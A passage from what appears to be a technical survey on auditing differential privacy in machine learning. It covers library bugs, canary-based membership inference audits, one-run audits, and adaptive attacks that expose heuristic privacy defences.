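Their own audits found a different leak in diffprivlib, IBM's DP library. Its version of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, adds noise to the number of records in each class and lets users see the noisy counts, but it forces those counts to add up to the exact size of the dataset. Given two datasets that differ by one record, anyone can add up the counts and know for certain which one the model trained on. The audit reported the largest epsilon it could show, whatever epsilon the user had asked for. Lu and colleagues recommend publishing only the proportion of records in each class.

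Another apparent violation that Lu and colleagues found came from a mismatch of definitions. Some DP guarantees compare datasets that differ by adding or removing one record, and others compare datasets that differ by replacing one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the same program can have twice the epsilon under the replacement definition. The library's random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, used the add-or-remove definition. When Lu and colleagues audited it by replacing records, the lower bound exceeded the stated epsilon, and the violation disappeared once they used the library's definition. A user who assumed the replacement definition could still have had twice the epsilon they expected.

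Auditing also works for systems with no central database, such as those using local differential privacy, where each person's device randomises their answer before sending it. Arcolezi and Gambs (2024), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, audited pure-LDP, a Python package of such protocols. They found faults in protocols where a device writes the person's answer as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that answer. The device should then keep the 1 with probability p and turn each 0 into a 1 with a smaller probability q.

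The package implemented these steps incorrectly. It began with all zeros, turned each into a 1 with probability q, and then set the true answer's position to 1 with probability p. If that position was already a 1, nothing changed it back, so the true answer showed up too often. In one of the protocols, at a claimed epsilon of 1, p is 0.5 and q is about 0.27, and the faulty program shows the true answer 63% of the time instead of 50%. That raises the real epsilon to about 1.55. At large epsilons the audit missed the bug, because the true answer was already very likely to appear. The package's developers fixed the bug as soon as they heard about it.

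An audit needs a strong attack to catch a small error. One version of PrivBayes, a program that generates artificial records from noisy statistics, added noise on the wrong scale. A privacy researcher found the error by reading the code and reported it. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) then tested whether an audit could have found it automatically. For claimed epsilons of 1 and 2, the audit gave lower bounds of 2.03 and 3.92, which revealed the error. If the attack had shown only half of the real leakage, the bounds would have been about 1 and 2, and the faulty program would have passed. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) also argues for strong attacks when auditing DP-SGD. It gets much stronger bounds from few training runs by using what the auditor knows about how the noise works, and it urges developers to add such audits to their routine tests.

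### Developers auditing their own code

Berrada, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) did this for *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, in which they trained classifiers for chest X-rays and other images with DP. They published their training code and audited it on a network that classifies MNIST digits and is small enough to train a million times.

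They first searched for the settings that would make a canary easiest to detect, and found that a blank image worked better than random noise or a mislabelled digit. For each setting, they then trained 500,000 models with the canary and 500,000 without. They used the first 10,000 of each to choose the threshold and the rest to measure the attack. The table gives the lower bounds at 99.9% confidence.

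| Claimed ε | Lower bound, 60,000 digits | Lower bound, 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 2.46 |
| 8 | 2.15 | 4.33 |

None of the bounds exceeds the claimed epsilon. With 490,000 models of each kind, a perfect attack could have shown an epsilon of about 11, so a shortage of runs does not explain the low bounds. Changing the dataset made more difference, and a canary among 100 digits was much easier to detect than one among 60,000. An error that doubled the real epsilon would probably have escaped the tests on 60,000 digits. In the table, a program with an epsilon of 8 gave a bound of only 2.15 on that dataset, which is consistent with a claim of 4. The tests on 100 digits would probably have caught the error at claimed epsilons of 2 and 4, but not at 1. Berrada and colleagues call such tests incomplete, because a violation can exist even if the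 audit finds none. They also wrote separate tests for the critical parts of the code and had independent reviewers read it.

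## How strong an audit's adversary should be

Berrada and colleagues audited their own code with an attacker who saw only each finished model's response to one blank image, and the resulting lower bounds on epsilon were well below the claimed values. Differential privacy also covers attackers who watch every training step and write part of the training data. Audits with such attackers usually produce higher bounds, but few real models face anyone with that much power.

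An adversary's strength should depend on the audit's purpose. A developer looking for errors in code should use the strongest adversary the guarantee covers, because any leakage above the guaranteed limit refutes the claim. A company that wants to know what its customers could learn should give the adversary a customer's access, but the results won't apply to anyone with more access.

### Access to training and control of the data

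*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) sorts audit adversaries by whether they see the model after every training step or only at the end, and by whether they insert ordinary inputs, such as images, or choose gradients directly. Many auditing papers call an adversary who sees every step white-box and one who sees only the finished model black-box, even if the latter also gets the model's weights. The paper avoids both terms because authors use them inconsistently.

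The adversary's control over the data ranges from a single natural record to the entire dataset.

| What the adversary inserts | What the audit gains | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| One natural record | An estimate of an ordinary person's exposure | Nothing, but the signal is weak and the bound is often near zero |
| One crafted record, such as a mislabelled image | A stronger signal | Few people's records look like this, though anyone who contributes data could plant one |
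| Crafted gradients | The largest push that clipping allows, at every step | Only somebody inside the training process can insert one |
| The whole dataset | The worst case that the proof allows for | The resulting model is usually useless |

An audit from 2021 took the last option to its extreme by training on either one record or none. Its lower bound on epsilon nearly reached the proved value, but the audit needed thousands of training runs. When the same researchers used ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, their lower bound was below 1 for a proved epsilon of 8, even though the attacker still saw every training step and inserted gradients.

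### A tight audit from two training runs

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* closed most of that gap without a crafted dataset. Its canary is a gradient that is zero at every weight except one, where it equals the clipping threshold. Ordinary records contribute almost nothing at that weight, so the attacker sees the added noise there, plus the canary if present.

At every step, the auditor computes the noisy gradient from a batch with the canary and a batch without it, and records the value at the chosen weight. A run of 2,500 steps yields thousands of these observations, whereas earlier audits yielded one per trained model. The audit takes about as much computation as training two models.

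The audit also uses the known shape of the noise. DP-SGD adds noise that follows a bell curve, so the observations form two bell curves of equal width, one shifted by the canary. The distance between them in standard deviations, called μ, determines every achievable pair of error rates. The auditor can calculate it from the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR), the share of members wrongly called non-members:

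μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 31% and an FPR of 23%. Their ratio is about 1.35, so the direct calculation gives an epsilon of only 0.3. But μ is about 0.25, and noise with that μ has an epsilon of 1 at a delta of one in 100,000. No attack on this noise could have a higher TPR at that FPR. The direct calculation would reach 1 only at extremely low error rates, which take very many observations to measure. In the paper's comparison, the direct calculation needed 100 million observations to come close to the proved epsilon, while the calculation from μ needed 1,000.

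The auditor then combines the steps. If every step uses all the data, the total μ for T steps is √T times the μ for one step. If batches are random, the auditor combines the steps with a numerical privacy accountant. The table gives the resulting bounds for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, at 95% confidence.

| Proved ε | Bound from the direct calculation | Bound using the shape of the noise |
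|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 |

A Bayesian method of accounting for chance raises the figure from 5.80 to 7.09, but the two are not strictly comparable because the Bayesian method treats uncertainty differently.

An audit with tighter bounds can detect smaller mistakes. The researchers planted errors in a program with a claimed epsilon of 1.27. When they made the noise slightly too small, so that the true epsilon was 1.57, the new method detected the violation. Three older methods missed it even when the true epsilon was 2.17. When the researchers clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, every method detected a fault, but the older methods gave bounds below 10, which might have suggested that some privacy remained, while the new method gave a bound above 35.

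In most of this audit's experiments, the canary was in every batch, so the test covered clipping and noise but not the random choice of batches. The researchers say the audit would probably miss an error in how a program draws its batches.

### When the adversary sees only the finished model

The same paper also tested weaker attackers. One that could insert only images, but still saw every training step, got lower bounds close to the proved epsilon on one type of network when that epsilon was below 10, and much looser bounds on a simpler network. Another saw only the finished model. Using 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 without, it got a lower bound of about 1.6 when the proved epsilon was 8. It detected no leakage on a dataset of random pixels and labels.

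The attack worked well when the researchers kept the clipping but removed the noise, giving bounds between 23 and 41 out of a maximum of 44 for that many models. So the noise made the canary hard to detect, either because a finished model leaks less than the proof allows or because detecting the canary takes a better attack.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, improved the attack by choosing the model's starting weights. The DP-SGD proof holds for any starting weights, including ones an adversary picks. They first trained a network without privacy on similar images, so that it already handled ordinary images well. Ordinary images then produced small gradients, which made the canary's large gradient stand out.

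At a proved epsilon of 10, audits in which the adversary chose the starting weights gave lower bounds on epsilon of 6.48 for MNIST and 4.96 for CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41 and 0.69 from ordinary random starting weights. With only 1,000 training images, the bounds rose to 7.21 and 6.95. Retraining only the last layer of a network pretrained on public images gave a bound of 8.30. An adversary who chooses the starting weights is plausible in that last case, because developers often download a public model made by someone else and fine-tune it on private data.

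Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained only 100 models with the canary and 100 without for each full-training audit. With so few models, the direct calculation could not show an epsilon above about 3.3 at 95% confidence, even for a perfect attack. The higher figures depend on μ, and so on the assumption that the leak follows a bell curve even for outcomes too rare for anyone to have observed. This assumption matters little when refuting a claim, because correctly noised training on full batches can't exceed its proved μ. It matters more when estimating how much a finished model leaks, because that leak may not follow a bell curve.

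Modi and colleagues warn that this extrapolation can inflate a bound, and so can choosing the attack's threshold on the same models that the auditor measures. They give counterexamples in which these shortcuts are not formally valid. *Tight Auditing* used both shortcuts, as did Annamalai and De Cristofaro.

They also show how far a black-box audit's bound can fall below the proved epsilon. Their training method periodically drops the most unusual examples, such as those with the largest gradients in their class. The filter scores each example using only that example and the already noised model, so two datasets that differ by one record still differ by at most one after filtering, and the proved epsilon stays the same. The model loses little accuracy, but the filter removes planted images so reliably that audits by an attacker who inserts images and sees the finished model give bounds near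 zero.

Modi and colleagues accept that this could be because the filtered models are more private than the proof implies or because existing audits are missing something. They treat attackers who insert gradients as a separate, stronger and often unrealistic threat, and note that a trainer can exclude them by computing all gradients in-house and publishing no intermediate models.

### Efficient, end-to-end and tight

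In their 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues set three aims for a DP audit. An efficient audit runs the training program only once or twice. An end-to-end audit leaves the program unmodified, feeds it inputs and looks only at the final output. A tight audit gives an estimate no lower than the true leakage. They found audits that achieve all three only for simple algorithms, such as adding noise to a single number.

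For DP-SGD, it is hard for an audit to be both end-to-end and tight. An end-to-end audit can't insert gradients or watch the training steps, the two powers that made *Tight Auditing* tight, but the privacy proof assumes an adversary who has both. If a finished model leaks less than the proof allows, no end-to-end audit can reach the proved epsilon, however good its attack. Nobody has a general proof for the finished model alone, so auditors can't tell how much of the gap between the measured and proved epsilon comes from weak attacks. Only one audit in the survey was both end-to-end and tight, and only for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network.

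An audit that uses only one training run is hard to make tight because the run supplies little evidence about any one canary. Planting many canaries or recording every step gives more evidence, but the canaries can interfere with one another, and an audit that records steps is no longer end-to-end. When the survey appeared, the best single-run audit of complete DP-SGD training gave a lower bound of about 4.5 at a proved epsilon of 8, even with access to every step. *Tight Auditing* avoided this limit by measuring individual steps and combining the results mathematically.

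Annamalai and colleagues suggest working first on two intermediate adversaries: one who inserts gradients but sees only the finished model, and one who sees every step but inserts only a record. They also propose an "auditing card" for each audit that lists the guarantee tested, the definition of neighbouring datasets, how batches are drawn, the threat model and the confidence level.

### Auditing with one training run

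Most developers cannot retrain a large model hundreds of times to audit it. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proved in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* that a single run can be enough if it contains many canaries.

1. Choose a set of canaries and toss a fair coin for each. Include it in the training data on heads and leave it out on tails.
2. Train the model once, on the included canaries and any ordinary data.
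3. Give each canary a score. An attacker who sees only the finished model uses its loss. One who sees every step adds up how far each update moved the model in the direction the canary would have pushed it.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses and compare the count with the largest that DP makes plausible.

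Ignoring delta, DP limits the chance that any one guess is right to e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% at an epsilon of 1. If an attacker makes 1,000 guesses at that epsilon, on average at most about 731 would be right, and luck would rarely take the total past 755. If the attacker gets 800 right, the claim that epsilon is 1 is almost certainly false, and the lower bound on epsilon at 95% confidence is about 1.25.

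Planting many records at once would normally ruin the calculation, because the limit for a group of records loosens with its size. Steinke and colleagues avoided this by using the independence of the coin tosses. They proved that, even if the attacker learns which earlier guesses were right, the next guess can't be more accurate than the limit for one record allows. Other researchers had already used the idea without a proof.

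The audit used CIFAR-10, 5,000 canary gradients and an attacker who saw every training step. At proved epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, its lower bounds on epsilon were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At a proved epsilon of 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

Black-box audits gave weaker results, which depended heavily on the set-up. Too few canaries gave too little statistical evidence, and with too many the model could not memorise them all. Adding ordinary training images also weakened the audit, although it had made no difference when the attacker inserted gradients. *UniAud* (2025) points out that black-box audits are loose where they matter most, in deployments whose developers reveal little about training.

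### Why one run can fall short

Part of the shortfall comes from the method's generality. Steinke and colleagues imagined an algorithm that releases a noisy value for each of 100,000 canaries and has a true epsilon of 4.38. The best audit guessed about only the 1,510 most extreme values and got 1,439 right, but its lower bound on epsilon was only 2.68. Their theorem covers every DP algorithm, including odd ones that usually behave well but very occasionally leak a great many records at once. To allow for these, it multiplies the effect of delta by a factor in the hundreds or thousands. The same factor applies to algorithms that add ordinary noise, even though they don't leak in this way.

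*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) shows that some of the shortfall would remain even with a perfect attacker and a delta of zero. It gives three examples of algorithms that provide no privacy but appear private in a one-run audit.

- An algorithm publishes one record picked at random. The auditor can identify that record, but one correct guess proves little, and every other guess is a coin toss.
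- An algorithm publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise nothing. If p is 1%, the audit will probably see nothing, and the expected share of correct guesses is 50.5%.
- An algorithm takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Somebody who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry exactly. The one-run auditor doesn't know the other entries, because coin tosses decided them all, and so learns nothing.

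Classic audits use many runs and fix all records but one, so with enough runs they can expose all three algorithms. Keinan and colleagues prove that a one-run audit approaches the true epsilon only if the number of canaries exposed at nearly that level keeps growing as the audit gets larger. Algorithms that process each record separately meet this condition.

DP-SGD adds gradients together, so its main problem is the one in the odd-or-even example, which Keinan and colleagues call interference. Giving each canary gradient its own weight in the network removes the interference but limits the number of canaries to the number of weights. Keinan and colleagues found that letting canaries share weights can help. In a small simulation with 1,000 weights and a proved epsilon of 2, the average bound rose from 0.49 with one canary per weight to 0.62 with eight. Beyond a certain number of canaries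 per weight, interference outweighed the extra evidence.

They also propose telling the attacker, after each guess, whether that canary was in the data. The attacker can then subtract that canary's effect before guessing about the next canary that shares its weight. They prove that the bound stays valid. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, the ordinary method got worse with more than five canaries per weight, while the adaptive one kept improving. These experiments were deliberately simple, and the gains may not carry over to a large network.

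### Getting more from each canary

A guess reduces a canary's score to a single bit, so a score just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores. Each canary's score is the sum of the values at its own weight over all T steps, divided by √T. The scores of excluded canaries are normally distributed around zero. Those of included canaries are approximately normal around √T × q × C, where q is the chance of being in a batch and C is the clipping threshold. With the paper's settings, that centre is about 4.1 and both distributions have a standard deviation of about 2.6.

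The auditor estimates the two curves from the scores, allows for sampling error, and takes the smallest epsilon among the pairs of curves that remain plausible. At a proved epsilon of 8, this gave a bound of 6.65. On the same task, the method of Steinke and colleagues gave 3.33, and a later one-run method by Mahloujifar and colleagues, which uses a finer description of DP than epsilon and delta, gave 4.70. Agrawal and colleagues got tighter bounds from 100 canaries than the other methods did from almost 2,500.

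They then planted three errors in a program that claimed an epsilon of 8.

| Error | True ε | Steinke and colleagues' method | Mahloujifar and colleagues' method | Agrawal and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the actual clipping threshold | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many training steps as the proof assumed | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Records sampled at twice the assumed rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

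A bound reveals an error only if it is above 8, so the oldest method missed all three errors and the newest caught them all. But the newest method's guarantee is narrower, because its bound is valid only if the scores follow bell curves and ordinary records add nothing at the canaries' weights. Agrawal and colleagues checked both assumptions and found close agreement, but the guarantee would not cover an error that changed the shape of the curves. The method is more efficient and closer to tight, but it needs access to every step and so gives up the end-to-end aim.

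*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) pursues the same goal by modelling how the results for different canaries depend on one another, and reports tight bounds for several common DP algorithms. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) improves the attack instead. With only one run, the auditor has no shadow models to show which canaries the model would fit well even without training on them, so the paper adapts an attack that predicts, from a record's features, how high its score would be if the model had not trained on it.

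### Designing better canaries

If the attacker can insert only records, the choice of record matters a great deal. In the black-box experiments of *Tight Auditing*, blank and mislabelled images worked best. For attackers who see every training step, the same researchers adjusted an image's pixels until its gradient pointed in a direction unrelated to the average gradient of the training data, which makes the image's effect easier to detect.

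*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimises canaries using metagradients, which measure how a small change in the training data would change the result of the whole training run. The method repeatedly adjusts the canaries to make it easier to tell the included ones from the excluded ones. Canaries optimised on a small network without any privacy protection still gave much tighter bounds on larger networks trained with DP. An auditor can therefore optimise the canaries once on a small model and reuse them on larger ones.

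In a one-run audit, hundreds of conspicuous canaries can obscure one another. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries, called IBIS, to limit this. At a proved epsilon of 10, IBIS and metagradient canaries clearly beat random and mislabelled images, and differed from each other by no more than one standard deviation. At an epsilon of 1, every kind of canary gave a bound near zero. The bounds also varied a great deal between runs: in one comparison at an epsilon of 10, the averages were 0.72 and 0.98, with standard deviations of about 0.4. A developer who ran such an audit once could easily get half or double the typical figure, and either would be far below 10.

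### Large language models

One-run audits would be most useful for language models, where even a few hundred training runs are unaffordable. Panda and colleagues applied the one-run method to language models, using canaries optimised for the purpose. Annamalai and colleagues cite this audit but don't count it among the tight ones.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) tested synthetic canary texts by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a language model with about one billion weights, using DP-SGD on data that included each canary once. The noise was 1/256 of the clipping threshold, small enough for the model to perform about as well as one trained without DP. The attack reached a TPR above 75% at an FPR of 25% with the synthetic canaries but not with the baseline canaries.

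This is good evidence about the canaries but hardly a test of DP. By the researchers' more realistic estimate, the guarantee corresponds to a μ of about 572, or an epsilon above 160,000, which is too large to rule out any attack. Detecting canaries at an epsilon low enough to advertise in a privacy claim is much harder, and the image results suggest that a one-run, black-box audit of a language model at an epsilon near 1 would find very little.

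### Shuffled batches and the random draws in the proof

Even a tight audit of clipping and noise does not test how a program picks its batches. Many programs shuffle the data but report an epsilon calculated for Poisson sampling, the independent random draws that the proof assumes.

If a program makes 100 batches per pass through the data, Poisson sampling at a rate of 1% leaves about 37% of records out of every batch and puts 26% in more than one. An attacker who finds no trace of a record can't conclude that it was missing from the dataset, and the proof relies on that uncertainty to justify a smaller epsilon. Shuffling puts every record in exactly one batch per pass, so an attacker who sees every step of a pass knows that a record in the dataset must have contributed to one of them.

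Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, compared shuffling with Poisson sampling by calculation instead of by attack. They derived lower bounds on the privacy loss of shuffled training over several passes through the data, using a simplified process that underlies the analysis of DP-SGD. They found a substantial gap and conclude that it casts serious doubt on the practice of shuffling the data while reporting privacy figures calculated for Poisson sampling.

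*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* audits the same practice with an attacker who computes the likelihood ratio for a canary gradient. Removing a record from shuffled data also changes how the remaining records fall into batches, so the audit instead replaces the record with a blank that contributes nothing. The guarantees for both kinds of batch then refer to the same change, as a fair comparison requires. Annamalai and colleagues don't count this audit as tight, because nobody has a tight proof for shuffling to compare it with.

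Developers can avoid the mismatch, which an audit can't repair. Modi and colleagues used Poisson sampling in their own experiments so that the proof would apply. Chua and colleagues describe how to do Poisson sampling on very large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. Another option in the survey by Annamalai and colleagues is balls-in-bins sampling, which randomly assigns each record to one of a fixed number of batches and then cycles through the batches. It has a tight proof if neighbouring datasets differ by a blanked record.

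## Defences that resisted only the attacks they were tested on

Heuristic defences lack the numerical guarantee that lets auditors test a DP claim, so their makers usually run some membership inference attacks and report that the attacks did badly. This is weak evidence if the attacks are weak. Attacks can fail on a model that still leaks if the defence changes the model in a way that the attacks' designers never considered.

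### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Testing with adaptive attacks is fair because an adversary can read the paper that describes the defence.

Most membership inference attacks, including LiRA, read the confidence scores that a model attaches to its answers. MemGuard, a defence from 2019, alters those scores before the model releases them, to confuse an attacker's classifier, but leaves the predicted label alone. It doesn't change the model's weights or remove anything the model memorised. Choquette-Choo and colleagues called this confidence masking in 2021 and got around it with attacks that use only the predicted label. For example, an attacker can shift or mirror a photograph several times and count how often the model still labels it correctly. The count tends to be higher for photographs from the training data.

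Much the same had happened with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err. Early defences looked robust until researchers adapted their attacks to them.

### Five defences under a stronger test

Aerni and colleagues looked for this problem in five defences. They left out several that other researchers had already circumvented, including MemGuard. Four of the five come from peer-reviewed papers that present them as privacy protection. The fifth, self-supervised learning, is a training method that some people assume is private.

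All the experiments used CIFAR-10. The researchers set aside 500 images for the audit and put the other 49,500 in every training set. For each defence they trained 64 models, with each audit image in the training data of half of them, and attacked each model using the other 63 as shadow models. This gave 32,000 guesses per defence, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms. They reimplemented each defence from its published design and chose the settings that gave the most privacy while keeping accuracy on new images at 88% or more.

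They then measured each defence twice. The conventional test ran LiRA on 500 ordinary images. The stronger test replaced those images with canaries that the defence was likely to protect badly. It also used a different attack where LiRA did not suit the defence.

| Defence | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, conventional test | TPR at 0.1% FPR, stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
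| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

HAMP trains a model to be less confident, then replaces the confidence scores in each answer with random ones in the same order. This confidence masking removes most of the information LiRA uses. Aerni and colleagues instead showed the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image, noted which ones it labelled correctly, and used the shadow models to learn which patterns of correct labels indicate that an image was in the training data. On ordinary images this nearly tripled the TPR. On mislabelled canaries it reached 28.5%, more than ten points above LiRA.

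HAMP performed best of the five defences, but the test may have overstated its protection. When the researchers ran LiRA on the model's scores before HAMP randomised them, it found more than twice as many of the canaries as the label-only attack did. The model had memorised those canaries, and a better label-only attack might find more of them.

RelaxLoss is meant to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. When the average loss on a batch drops below a set value, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again. This brings members' losses closer to those of non-members, and the conventional test detected little leakage. But the rule controls only the average over a batch, so the model can still fit a single mislabelled image very closely. Ordinary LiRA was enough to find 74.1% of the canaries, the worst result of any defence.

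Data-free distillation leaked less than any other defence in the conventional test, with a TPR of 1.3%, but with mislabelled canaries its TPR was 72.2%, the second worst. In this method, a "teacher" model trains on the private images, a generator learns from the teacher to make synthetic images, and a "student" model learns to give the teacher's answers on those. The method seems private because only the student is released, and it never trains on a real record. Some papers have also argued for its privacy by showing that the synthetic images do not look like the real ones. In the canary test, the student trained on neither the canaries nor their wrong labels, but it copied a teacher that had trained on both. Aerni and colleagues did not work out exactly how the information reached the student, and they failed to build an attack stronger than LiRA for this defence.

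In self-supervised learning, an encoder first learns from unlabelled images to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, and then a simple classifier on top of it learns the labels. LiRA tests for memorisation in the classifier, but most of it happens in the encoder. The adapted attack measures how similar the encoder's outputs are for altered copies of an image, because they are more similar for images it trained on. On ordinary images, the adapted attack raised the TPR for the MoCo version from 2.0% to 23.6%.

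Mislabelled canaries don't work here, because the encoder is trained without labels. The researchers instead used 500 ImageNet pictures, which look unlike the rest of the data. With white-box access to the encoder, their attack reached 65.0% for MoCo and 40.6% for SimCLR on these canaries. With access only to the finished classifier, an attacker got 3.6% and 7.1% on ordinary images, and the ImageNet canaries were again more exposed.

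### SELENA's proof

SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data and then uses them to teach a student model. To produce the answer that the student should learn for an image, it uses only the models that did not train on that image. Tang and colleagues, who designed SELENA, correctly proved that the 25 models reveal nothing about whether a record was in the training data if somebody queries them on that record alone, because the answer comes from models that did not train on it in either case.

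The student, however, learns from the answers on the whole training set. Suppose the data contains a photograph of a cat labelled "ship" and a nearly identical photograph with the right label. When SELENA labels the correctly labelled photograph, it skips the models that trained on it, but some of the models it uses did train on the mislabelled copy. Those models tend to label the cat a ship, and the student learns the mistake. An attacker who sees this can infer that the mislabelled photograph was in the data.

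Aerni and colleagues tested this by attacking the 25 models directly. When they queried the models on a canary, they could do no better than guess, as the proof implies, but querying on the canary's nearest neighbour worked about as well as attacking the finished student. The TPR against the student was 13.8% for mislabelled canaries without planted copies and 52.7% when each had a correctly labelled copy. The second figure is close to half because the copy was in the training data only half the time. When the researchers put a mislabelled copy of every canary in all the training sets, the TPR was 99.7%, but that threat model is close to letting the attacker tamper with the data.

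SELENA's designers conjectured that such pairs were unlikely in practice. CIFAR-10 does contain some, including a bird that closely resembles another bird mislabelled "airplane". They are rare, and most people in a dataset would not be affected, but a privacy promise made to each person must also hold for the few who have a near-double. Differential privacy covers these cases because it limits how much one record can affect the algorithm's entire output, including the model's behaviour on other records.

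### DP-SGD with a meaningless guarantee

The papers that proposed these defences mostly argued that DP-SGD reduces accuracy too much. None of them compared its defence with a DP-SGD model that scored above 80% on CIFAR-10, because they used older versions of the algorithm and kept epsilon to about 8 or less. Aerni and colleagues thought this unfair. They argued that because heuristic defences offer no guarantee, they should be compared with DP-SGD using little enough noise to match their accuracy, even though DP-SGD then loses its guarantee too.

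They tuned DP-SGD this way and used recent improvements to the training recipe. One model reached 88.3% accuracy with an epsilon above 3,000, and another reached 91.1% with an epsilon above 100 million. Neither epsilon limits what an attacker could do in principle. The highest TPR over three kinds of canary (mislabelled images, ImageNet pictures and plain uniform images) was 2.7% for the first model and 9.5% for the second. HAMP, the best of the five defences, was slightly less accurate than the first model and leaked ten times as much. SELENA and data-free distillation, the only two defences as accurate as the second model, leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

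The result makes sense because the algorithm can protect ordinary photographs better than its proof guarantees. Clipping still limits how far any one image can move the weights, and even a little noise obscures its remaining influence. The proof has to cover the worst possible dataset and record, which are much harder to protect.

DP-SGD's advantage did not hold at higher accuracy. When the researchers pushed it to 91.8%, its TPR rose to 63.2%, and SELENA beat it on both accuracy and privacy. They suspect that no method can be both very accurate and private on such data without using public images. They base this on Feldman's theorem that when a dataset has many rare kinds of example, the most accurate classifiers must memorise some of those examples' labels. Nobody has proved the researchers' stronger claim about defences.

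There is also reason for caution about the 2.7%. The researchers attacked DP-SGD with standard LiRA on the finished model because they knew of no adaptive attack that did better. Audits of DP-SGD show that attackers who see only the finished model often detect far less leakage than those who observe training. At an epsilon above 3,000, the privacy guarantee is too weak to rule out a better attack. The 2.7% is therefore evidence of resistance only to the attack tested, like the earlier evidence for the five defences, though it comes from a more careful test.

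### Limits of the re-test, and what came after

Aerni and colleagues used one dataset, arguing that most of the original evaluations used it and that one counterexample is enough to show that an evaluation is incomplete. They do not claim that their attacks or canaries are the best possible, so their TPRs estimate the least that each defence leaks. A hospital could not use these TPRs to predict how well a defence would protect its X-rays.

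Jälkö and colleagues come closest to a methodological reply. They criticise pooling scores from many records under one threshold, as the re-test does with its canaries. In their experiments, pooling overstated the average TPR in every setting. Recalibrating each record's scores brought the estimate close to the true average, even with only 64 shadow models. Pooling could therefore explain the difference between RelaxLoss at 74.1% and distillation at 72.2%, but the gap between HAMP's 28.5% and DP-SGD's 2.7% is probably too large to come from pooling alone. Jälkö and colleagues agree with the main point, that evaluations should concentrate on the most exposed records.

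*Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025), which presents its own heuristic method, repeats the finding that no defence in the re-test could compete with well-tuned DP-SGD. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) adopts the re-test's design of 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models and applies it to RelaxLoss, DP-SGD and undefended training.

*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) compares several defences and recommends regularisation and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Like the re-test, it finds that outliers and noisy examples are the ones at risk, but it still leaves the TPR at low FPRs for future work. It also suggests that heuristic defences may be useful when accuracy matters most and the DP alternative would have a large epsilon. In that situation, DP-SGD did better than all five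 defences up to about 91% accuracy.

*TIER* (2026) criticises MemGuard for failing against attacks that use attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer. TIER's own defence targets these attacks, so a good result against them would not show that it resists others. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) criticises earlier methods that add the same amount of noise to every output or set the amount by crude rules. Any defence that disturbs a model's scores needs to be tested against an attacker who ignores those scores. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) finds that membership inference attacks give conflicting results that also vary by chance, and that combining them gives a stronger attack, so surviving any single one is weak evidence of privacy.

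DP-SGD has since done well on other kinds of data and model. *DIME* (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images, on photographs of celebrities. No person's photographs appeared among both members and non-members. Without protection, five attacks had TPRs between 10.2% and 22.4% at an FPR of 1%. With DP-SGD at epsilons of 1, 4 and 10, no attack's TPR exceeded 1.8%, and all the AUCs were within three points of 50%. *DIME* calls this a complete defence, but that is too strong for the model with an epsilon of 10, because an average over ordinary photographs can hide one exposed person.

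### Condensed and synthetic data

Data-free distillation is one of several methods that place something between the private records and the released model. Another is dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a tiny artificial one that is nearly as good for training. In *Privacy for Free*, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at a leading machine learning conference in 2022, Dong, Zhao and Lyu argued that condensation also protects the original records.

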